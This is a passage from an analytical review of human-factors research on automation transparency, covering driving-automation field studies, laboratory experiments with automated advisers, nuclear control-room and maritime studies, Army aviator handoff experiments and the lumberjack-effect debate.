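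NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a large field study, found less cause for concern. 120 people borrowed instrumented cars for four weeks each and drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed control active. The drivers did other things at the wheel, but no more with the automation on than with it off. They responded to alerts to take over, and none of the alerts was associated with a crash or near-crash. The study recorded only 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, too few to rule out a moderate difference in risk.

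Familiarity may explain part of the disagreement. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019) examined two field studies and found that owners accustomed to these systems were nearly twice as likely to be doing something else while driving with the systems on as with them off. Drivers who had borrowed a car did not show this increase, possibly because four weeks is too short for complacency to develop.

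Crash investigations show what can happen when a driver takes over late or not at all. In April 2024, the US regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after analysing 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Without a comparable count for manual driving, we can't tell from these numbers whether Autopilot made crashes more common.

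Better feedback might have helped most in the 111 crashes, because those drivers may not have realised that they were steering again. A status display seems less likely to have helped the other 211 drivers, who could have seen the hazard through the windscreen. An alert would have helped them only if the car had detected the hazard, and partial automation can fail because it has not. Tesla added alerts in a recall in December 2023, but the regulator then opened a second inquiry, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

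Silence therefore explains little of the difference between partial automation and stability control. Partial automation displays more information, including a continuous sign that it is on and requests to take over. With stability control, the driver keeps driving, but with partial automation, the driver has the much harder task of staying alert with little to do, which Norman thought was the most dangerous position.

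### Comparing the systems

| | Stability control | Anti-lock brakes | Auto GCAS | Partial driving automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Large fall in single-vehicle crashes | Fewer crashes overall, but not fewer fatal ones | About a dozen credited F-16 saves | Meets situations it cannot handle in ordinary driving |
| Time for the operator to step in | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Several seconds in some cases, none in others |
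| Operator's duty | Steer as usual | Press the pedal hard and hold it | Fly as usual | Watch constantly and take over |
| Limits on authority | Brakes wheels and cuts power to follow the driver's steering | Adjusts braking that the driver has started | One recovery manoeuvre, which the pilot can override | Steers and controls speed continuously until the driver intervenes |
| Warning of failure | Yellow lamp | Warning lamp | Pilot checks before flight that it is on | Alert, if the system recognises its limit |

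The systems with good safety records act briefly, for a narrow purpose, when a person could seldom do better, and they do not depend on the operator to catch their mistakes. MCAS also had a narrow purpose, but it could act repeatedly and relied on pilots to correct it. Anti-lock brakes fall in between because they do the fast work but require the driver to cooperate in a way that may feel wrong.

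The table cannot show which of these properties matters most, because it covers only four systems and the properties tend to occur together. For example, a function that acts in a fraction of a second usually also has a narrow purpose and leaves the operator's duty unchanged.

Crash statistics do not isolate the effect of silence either. They compare vehicles that have a system with vehicles that lack it, and seldom a silent version with an announced version of the same system. Stability control could save thousands of lives and still save more with a better signal, or with no signal. Toyota offered a possible comparison because it used a sound as well as a lamp, and NHTSA knew of no other manufacturer that did so. But Toyota's cars and customers differ from other companies' in many ways.

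A comparison would be fairer if a manufacturer changed the signal partway through a model's production and left everything else the same. Suppose one car in 1,000 has a serious single-vehicle crash each year, and removing the signal changes that risk by a tenth. Researchers would then need about 1.5 million car-years of driving with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

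## Laboratory experiments that vary what an automated adviser reveals

In laboratory experiments, researchers give people the same task and the same automated adviser, and vary only how much of the adviser's reasoning appears on the screen. Crash records seldom allow this comparison. The researchers also decide when the advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people catch the errors.

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has done much of this work, using versions of one task in a series of experiments. The group consulted Australian defence scientists when designing its displays.

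### One mission in the vehicle task

The participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to search an area. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. Plan A was the right choice in 75% of missions.

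A map shows three scores for each vehicle: how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could spot it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower scores are better, and each mission gives the three scores different weights. The map also has symbols for conditions such as rain. A condition changes one of a vehicle's scores only if it is on that vehicle's path.

In an invented example, travel time carries 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and Vehicle 2 needs 36, but a storm on Vehicle 1's path adds 14 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender does not account for the storm and proposes Vehicle 1.

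The sparse display shows the participant this advice and a table with a larger row for travel time, because travel time matters most. To check the advice, they have to find the storm on the map and do the addition themselves.

The fuller display also labels Vehicle 1 "better" on travel time and draws a bar for each vehicle's final score. Symbols above each bar show the conditions that the Recommender took into account. Vehicle 1's bar shows 30 minutes and has no storm symbol, so a participant who compares it with the map can see that the software missed the storm. But the bar is also the shorter of the two and is outlined in green, which seems to confirm the wrong advice to anyone who looks only at the bars.

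After each choice, the participant learns whether they and the Recommender were right. On a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender makes a mistake too small to change which vehicle is better. Participants who spot an error therefore have to work out whether it matters before rejecting the advice.

### Three effects that an average can hide

A fuller display can help people accept correct advice, help them reject wrong advice, or make them more willing to agree with any advice. An overall accuracy score mixes these effects, so experimenters count hits (correct acceptances) and correct rejections separately. If H is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. Bias, c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, measures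 how far a person leans towards agreeing or disagreeing, and a negative value means a lean towards agreeing.

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and higher percentages become positive numbers.

The table below uses invented results for 100 missions, on 80 of which the advice is correct.

| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
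| Correct advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right choices in total | 84 | 88 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.57 |

Total accuracy and sensitivity both improve with the fuller display, but the operator catches one fewer error. For each extra error the operator accepts, the fuller display prevents five needless rejections, so it does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is over five times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. In the vehicle task the two mistakes are equally bad, because both send the wrong vehicle. In a cockpit, rejecting correct advice may only waste time, while accepting wrong advice may cause a crash.

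The actual results of the 2024 experiment were similar. With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often, showed higher sensitivity, and were more inclined to agree with the advice, but they rejected wrong advice just as often. They also made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy and bias when they pooled six of the group's experiments.

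This may be because the display does much of the arithmetic. People who accept its scores without checking them will choose quickly and correctly when the Recommender's calculations are right, and will repeat its mistake when they are wrong. The group has called for eye tracking to find out how closely people examine the fuller display.

Other experiments with similar tasks have had different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes one in which more transparency helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people more biased towards agreeing and worse at rejecting wrong advice. Fuller displays left error detection unchanged in the vehicle studies, but that result may not apply to every display.

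### Reliable advisers, high stakes and short deadlines

What people need from a display may depend on how often the adviser is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an automated adviser, the Recommender, that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw its final scores for each vehicle, but only half saw how it had calculated them. Participants also had to judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate, and a correct acceptance counted only if that judgment was also right.

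Without the calculations, people made fewer correct acceptances when the Recommender was less reliable, but its reliability made no significant difference when the calculations were shown. Seeing them apparently helped people recognise good advice from a source they knew was often wrong.

Seeing the calculations did not help people catch the rare mistakes of the more reliable Recommender, but it did not noticeably make them less careful either. They rejected 65% of its wrong advice, about the same as the 67% rejected by people who did not see its calculations. People who saw the calculations of the less reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong advice.

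The 11-point gap is only moderate evidence. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but their overall test found no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections. Each person with the 90% Recommender also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so their individual rates are imprecise.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine the display less closely when the adviser is usually right. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since most checks would find nothing. But it weakens the case for transparency, because organisations mostly want to deploy reliable systems. Operators of those systems would have the least reason to study the display, and would need it only on the rare occasions when the system was wrong.

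People may check automated advice more when the stakes are higher. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), some decisions had more money at stake than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a penalty. On high-risk decisions they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

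The more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate, but it reduced checking and removed the extra time people otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count both as benefits, which they are if the display gave people the information they would have got from the calculator. If people checked less only because the reasoning looked convincing, the same result would be a warning sign. The number of checks alone is not enough to tell which happened.

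The effect of stakes is also uncertain. Tatasciore and colleagues later used the same kind of financial incentive in one of their experiments, and it had no effect on how accurately people used the advice.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. This matters because the case against silent automation rests largely on emergencies. A fuller display may still help when time is short, but these results give no reason to expect it to make up for the lack of time.

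### Information without a recommendation

Some researchers think recommendations discourage people from thinking. If so, it might be better to give operators the analysis and let them draw their own conclusions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students. One group saw no extra information, another saw the software's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how it had calculated them. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

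People chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. When they had recommendations, people with extra information chose correctly on 91% of missions, more often than people without it. When they had no recommendations, people with extra information chose correctly on 86% of missions, not significantly more often than people without it.

The evidence that information helps only alongside a recommendation is weak. The benefit of information was significant when people had a recommendation and nonsignificant when they did not, but that does not show that the two benefits differ. The interaction between information and recommendations, which tests that difference directly, was not significant. The experiment does count against the researchers' original prediction that information would help more when people had no recommendation.

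There was some sign that people examined the information more closely when they had to decide alone. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Both scores may be high partly because people knew they would have to judge the software's information on every mission, and so checked it more carefully than they would at work.

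This experiment comes closer than most to testing a silent adviser, because one group received recommendations with no reasoning. People who saw some of the reasoning chose more accurately than that group, but they were also more inclined to agree with the software and took longer to make correct decisions.

Correct decisions took longer with partial information than with full information. Across missions with and without recommendations, they took an average of 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores alone, and 15.7 seconds when people could also see the calculations. People who saw only the final scores may have tried to reconstruct how the software had reached them. Translucent design tries to save operators effort by showing them less, but it may give them more work if it leaves out the step they need for checking.

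### Disclosure on request

Letting operators ask for an explanation is another possible compromise. They would not have to look at information they did not want, and they might read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using a Recommender that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, participants previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and chose either a sparse or a fuller display before they saw the advice. In the second, they started with the sparse display and could ask for the fuller one at any time. They chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. About a fifth of participants never chose it, and a tenth always did.

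People mostly chose the fuller display when they expected a mission to be hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions for which they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. The amount of money at stake did not significantly affect their choice.

Having the choice did not improve sensitivity, and in the first experiment it increased people's workload, perhaps because choosing took effort.

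This result does not rule out a benefit from disclosure on request, because the fixed fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall in either experiment. People were unlikely to gain much by requesting information that helped them little when it was always shown. In the second experiment, the fuller display was no better than the sparse one in the first block of 50 missions but improved sensitivity in the last block, so a short trial may underestimate a display that people need time to learn.

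Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people could ask for more information and did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of the information, and were about equally accurate.

Disclosure on request may work for difficult decisions, but it is poorly suited to failures that the automation does not report, because an operator who does not suspect a fault has little reason to ask about one. A mission can look easy because the software has overlooked something, and an operator who relies on that impression may not open the explanation when it would be most useful.

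### Explanations before the task and confidence ratings during it

Operators who learn beforehand how an adviser works do not have to read an explanation while they are busy. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied this with a simulated ship that had to avoid another vessel. In their first experiment, 72 students each saw 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended what to do, and participants then had eight seconds to act. Four of its 32 recommended turns were wrong.

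An earlier study used a similar aid that was right about 87% of the time, but people followed its advice only 71% of the time. These people had learned a navigation rule that normally requires a ship to turn right and pass behind the other. They followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. Ships passed much closer together when people rejected the advice.

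Pharmer and colleagues changed Caskade so that it took the navigation rules into account, and told participants so before they began. Participants followed the advice more often and performed better than in the earlier study. The researchers attribute the improvement to the explanation.

The comparison cannot establish this because the researchers compared separate studies, without randomly assigning people to receive the explanation, and also changed the advice itself. Users may agree more with an aid that gives weight to a rule they already believe in, even if nobody explains how the aid works. A better test would give everyone the new version of Caskade and explain it to only half of them.

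In a second experiment, half the participants saw a rating of Caskade's confidence alongside each recommendation, but this had no benefit. People followed Caskade less on harder problems, where the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. Caskade made more mistakes on those problems, which the researchers think lowered people's trust.

The vehicle task shows more clearly why confidence ratings may not help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. When it was only somewhat confident, these participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They also took longer to decide. The labels changed how willing people were to agree but did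 not make them better at telling which advice was wrong, and the fuller display did not help them use the labels better.

Confidence ratings can work when they are more informative. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were better off rejecting it. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, as in the vehicle task, rejecting all of it does more harm than good. Operators then need another way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

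Together these studies offer some support for explaining the adviser beforehand, but they do not isolate the effect of timing. The explanation before the ship task described the factors the aid used, while the ratings during the task showed the aid's confidence level. To test timing alone, experimenters would have to give people the same explanation either before or during the task.

### An explanation that made people less careful

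In the vehicle task, the fuller display at least contains the evidence that a recommendation is wrong, but explanations can also make advice sound reasonable without helping anyone check it. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 90 people chose the faster of two routes on 19 traffic maps. The participants believed an AI system was advising them, but the researchers had prepared all the advice.

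On each map, the system recommended leaving the original route because of a disruption. In four cases the recommendation was wrong because the disruption was not on the original route. One group saw only the map and the recommendation. The other group also read what had caused the disruption, such as an accident, and why they should change course, such as to avoid a traffic jam.

The explanations made people worse at the task. The median participant followed two of the four wrong recommendations with explanations and one without. On average, people with explanations followed wrong advice about 25 percentage points more often and correct advice about 5 points less often, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more willing to agree.

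The content of the explanations probably matters, because they described the cause of the disruption, while the system's mistakes concerned its location. The researchers suggest that the extra details may have distracted people from the map, or that people may accept advice more readily when it comes with any plausible reason. Either could explain the drop in error detection, but the experiment cannot show which is right because it did not measure attention or test meaningless explanations.

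Participants' self-reports did not match their behavior. Those who received explanations said they were less inclined to hand work over to AI, yet they followed more of its wrong advice. Across both groups, 88% said they had not trusted the system blindly. A designer who relied only on questionnaires could have concluded that the explanations made people more careful.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only four wrong recommendations and the data violated some assumptions of the main statistical analysis. A second test without those assumptions also found a clear difference between the groups. Participants received neither payment nor feedback, so they had less reason to be careful and less chance to learn from mistakes than people in the vehicle experiments.

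The researchers based their task on an experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which a similar kind of explanation made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People in that experiment did best when they saw reasons for a suggested change of route. They did worse when they saw no reasons, or when they saw the reasons and also how recent the system's data were. The results may differ because Wright's participants had several tasks to do at once.

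In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised average trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the explanation as without it (71% of the time overall), so the higher trust was not a sign that they had become better at using the aid.

### What laboratory failures leave out

The vehicle task is open to Loft's criticism that randomly timed failures give participants little chance to learn when to expect them. Operators in aviation and defence can often learn this, because their systems perform poorly in recognisable conditions. An experienced operator might know, for example, that a sensor is unreliable in fog and check it more closely then.

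Random failures could make a display of the adviser's reasoning look more or less useful than it would be at work. The display may matter more in the laboratory, where people have no other way to predict a mistake. But operators who see the reasoning for several months might use it to learn when the system tends to fail, and a two-hour experiment cannot measure that benefit. An experimenter could begin to test this by making the Recommender miss storms but never traffic, then checking whether people with the fuller display learn the pattern sooner.

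Automated advisers also fail very often in the laboratory. In the vehicle experiments, they were wrong on up to about a third of missions, and participants usually received feedback after each mission, so they soon knew that mistakes were common. Loft points out that people at work increasingly supervise almost perfect automation, and that people often miss the first failure they encounter but become better at detecting later ones.

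This changes which of the three effects matters most. If an adviser is right 999 times in 1,000, operators will probably accept nearly all its correct advice whatever the display shows. The display could then do little to increase acceptance of correct advice, which was the improvement the vehicle experiments found most consistently. It would be useful mainly if it helped people reject the one wrong recommendation, and those experiments found no consistent improvement in that.

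The Recommender's mistakes are also simpler than many real ones. It overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect, but the map is always accurate. If a faulty sensor fed false data to both the Recommender and the map, as the angle-of-attack vane did to MCAS and the captain's instruments, comparing the two displays would not reveal the error. The experiments are therefore a better test of whether people can catch errors in reasoning than of whether they can catch false inputs.

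Participants in most of these studies were students or other novices with no more than a few hours of training, and they usually had only one task. Professional operators know more and have more to lose, but they also have more demands on their attention. It is hard to predict from these results whether a fuller display would help professionals more or less than novices.

Testing whether operators catch a first failure would require much larger samples, because each person can provide only one observation. If half of operators caught the failure with a sparse display and 65% caught it with a fuller one, researchers would need about 340 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment on changing reliability had 193 people, divided among four conditions.

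## Experiments with professional operators

Students in the vehicle task judged one recommendation at a time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that professionals more often supervise automation that is already running and step in when they have to. Experiments with professionals therefore come closer to the situation that worried the cockpit researchers. But their results are harder to interpret, because many things happen at once in a realistic simulator and researchers can rarely recruit more than a few dozen qualified people.

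### Automation in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant's response to the crew's actions. The work came out of a long-running research programme at Halden, in Norway. According to IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*, twenty organisations from twelve countries take part in and fund the programme.

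In the first two experiments, the displays showed what the plant's component-level automation was doing. A nuclear plant has many small automatic devices, each responsible for one part of the process. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, divide them into five kinds:

- Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
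- Limitations keep the plant within its set operating values.
- Protections keep it within its safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Any of these can change the plant, or stop the crew from changing it, without a command at that moment. Suppose an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens. The pump may have broken, or an interlock may be preventing it from starting. The operator can tell immediately if the display shows the interlock, but otherwise has to work it out from other readings.

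Both experiments appeared to confirm that crews perform better when they can see what this automation does. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that component-level transparency led to faster responses to both minor and major upsets.

The third experiment used software that controlled the plant by carrying out the crew's operating procedures, while separate "agent displays" showed what it was doing. This time, the benefits of transparency did not appear. The result is awkward for critics of silent automation, who would expect operators to need the most information about the automation with the widest control. This software controlled far more of the plant than any single interlock or controller.

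Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 Halden experiment that was probably this one. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did the basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant. The experimenters also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so any effect of transparency had to be detected amid a lot of other variation.

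Unfamiliarity and a crowded design are therefore two possible reasons for the result. Crews may also have learned little from the agent displays. Operators already know their written procedures, so they can often predict what software that follows them will do next, but they may not know that an interlock is active. The location of the information may also matter, because operators have to look away from the plant displays to consult a separate one. Experimenters could test this last explanation by showing the agent's actions next to the components it is operating. Skraaning and Jamieson do not choose between such explanations, but they warn designers not to assume that what works for components will work for agents.

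### Navigators and the time it takes to read reasons

Ships may soon have agents of this kind. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes ships that sail themselves while a person at a remote station monitors them, assists and takes over when necessary. That person must understand the ship's plan for avoiding other vessels. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to decide what a display should show, then developed designs in workshops with five.

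Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report the main experiment in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They showed 34 navigators the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, in 16 traffic situations of two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

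More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but with a more transparent display the navigators still understood the system's reasoning well. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to work out what it had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in applications where time is short.

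The nuclear crews had responded faster with more transparent displays. The difference may arise because operators already want to know whether an interlock is active, while an account of the system's reasoning gives them more to read before acting. A navigator with several minutes before two ships meet has time to read it, but one in a narrow channel may not.

Workload may also have stayed the same only because the navigators had enough time. People can handle extra information by taking longer instead of working harder, but a deadline prevents this. The navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed them, so the results are better evidence about understanding than about whether a supervisor would catch a dangerous plan and correct it in time.

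### Army aviators: what the display shows and who decides

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) varied both how much the automation revealed and whether it needed the pilot's consent. Their experiment is unusual because it tests silence and strength together.

Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation. They did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights within five seconds, following radio instructions addressed to their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the right levels. Software could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks under way, without sensors on the pilot. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software chose the task whose removal would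 help most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software chose a task to give back.

With voluntary handoff, the software turned a switch red to suggest giving a task to the automation, or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. Forced handoff was strong automation with no directability, because the software moved tasks back and forth by itself and the pilot could not overrule it.

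The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. It also let pilots partly adjust how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more information from the effect of more control.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and that the opaque one gave pilots better comprehension and projection (the second and third levels of situation awareness). They consider an opaque display with voluntary handoff the best combination and recommend it as the default for Army aircraft, with more transparency in training or when a pilot asks for it. This looks like good evidence that disclosure overloads operators.

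However, the averages they report support only part of this conclusion. For the workload analysis, they put a minus sign in front of each performance score so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table removes these minus signs, so higher is better in every row except the first.

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
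| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

On these figures, pilots with the transparent display multitasked more efficiently, did slightly better with the warning lights and were much better at projection. All three differences were statistically significant. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as Vogl and colleagues say, but pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays.

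The most likely explanation is that Vogl and colleagues lost track of the minus signs and read a high reversed score as good multitasking when it meant poor multitasking. Their main statistical test doesn't show which display was better, because it combines many measures and tests only whether the two displays differed. If the published averages are mislabelled, the original conclusion could still be right. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence for making opaque displays the default.

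The benefit of voluntary handoff is clearer. Pilots who made the decision themselves scored higher on comprehension with either display and did much better on the radio task. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which a pilot who had operated the switches would easily remember. The benefit is still real, because knowing what the automation currently controls is a large part of mode awareness, and these pilots kept track of it better when it could not change without them.

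Pilots also spent less of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated when handoff was voluntary (12% to 14%) than when it was forced (18% to 33%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-founded trust. But the automation did the fuel task imperfectly, so the pilots could equally have been relying on it too much.

The opaque display with forced handoff was the condition closest to strong and silent automation. It had the lowest scores for projection and multitasking, but comprehension was worst with the transparent display and forced handoff. Showing pilots the rules for a takeover evidently did not help them keep track of takeovers they could not control.

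The automation made mistakes throughout, but no pilot had to cope with a sudden loss of it or with a hidden fault. In all four conditions, the experimenters set it to score about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the circle-tracking task, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better. They also signalled some of its mistakes, for example by playing static when it selected the wrong radio channel. The extra panel explained when the software would take over a task, but not how well it was doing the task.

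The experiment can help estimate c from the earlier worked example, the loss caused by the attention a display takes up. It cannot show whether the display would improve a pilot's chance of recovering from a serious failure, which is the main reason for having the display.

### The lumberjack effect

The strength of automation depends on how much of the work it does, as well as on who decides on a handoff. The lumberjack effect predicts that as automation does more, routine performance improves but performance after a failure gets worse. It also predicts lower workload and less situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. More automation should make an operation faster and more accurate, but leave the surgeon worse off if the system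 makes an error.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by results, and treated differences that were not significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if results improve with every increase in automation, −1 if they get worse every time, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

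| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, although the evidence on workload was weak and the individual experiments had conflicting results. The correlations show how consistently results changed, not by how much, so a figure of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

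Onnasch and colleagues thought the danger was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But the individual results show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. The idea is plausible, since people who no longer choose actions get less practice at thinking about them, but this is little evidence for a design rule.

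The meta-analysis also provides only limited evidence about silence. Its results for performance after automation broke down concern automation that stopped, leaving people to do the task by hand, whereas MCAS kept acting on a false reading. Onnasch and colleagues did count errors such as following wrong advice, but only as signs of lost situation awareness, which was not always measured separately. They also checked whether clearer displays reduced the trade-off and found no relation, though they had too few experiments to rule one out.

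### Nuclear crews who became more aware

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, so it was unclear whether the effect would hold for experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed nuclear crews. Eight crews of three used four versions of a computerised procedure system, ranging from manual operation to a high degree of automation.

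Each scenario began with a routine test of the reactor system's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, so the procedure software could not go on to its next step. The crew had to notice the problem and close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the pressure relief system back into use, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve both times. The stuck valve and the plant fault were different in each version.

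The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would be less aware of the situation and handle the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness increased with the degree of automation. They found no significant effect on workload, response time or how well crews dealt with the failure.

They report that the effect accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness. That figure appears to describe the steady upward trend across the four versions. The overall comparison of the versions was only marginally significant, F(3, 63) = 2.68, and by the usual formula it accounts for about 11% of the variation, (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63). The trend is still evidence against a loss of awareness, but the 30% figure makes the result look stronger than the overall test does.

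Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons to doubt the prediction. In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as expected, but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

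In the highly automated 2009 experiment, the Halden researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They used awareness and performance scores, video, interviews and the judgement of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crew seemed to be in the loop. Experts examined the 17 more closely but did not find the loss of performance they had expected. The search provides evidence about one kind of operation, but it did not compare different degrees of automation.

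### Objections and replies

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the valve experiment was not a proper test. Endsley added objections in a 2024 commentary, and Skraaning and Jamieson answered both.

Wickens and colleagues first objected that the lumberjack effect is about failures of automation, but here a valve failed while the procedure software worked as designed. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew manage a broken valve. Endsley supports the lumberjack effect but disagrees on this point, because in many failures in service, something outside the software creates a situation it cannot handle. Endsley's view seems right, since the software reached its limit and the crew had to take over. But the software stopped when it reached that limit, which is much easier to notice than continuing with the wrong action.

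The objections to the awareness measure are more serious. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether their ratings agreed with experts'. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators might already have worked out what had gone wrong. A crew that understood the fault 20 minutes late could still have scored well.

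Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the stuck valve was a problem throughout the scenario, so experienced operators were continually updating their picture of it and did not need to reconstruct it afterwards. They also explain that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure that had correlated moderately with an established test of awareness in two studies, but that evidence supports the eye-tracking measure, not the questionnaire that replaced it. The ratings probably show that crews with more automation ended up with a better idea of which readings mattered, but not that they noticed the problem sooner.

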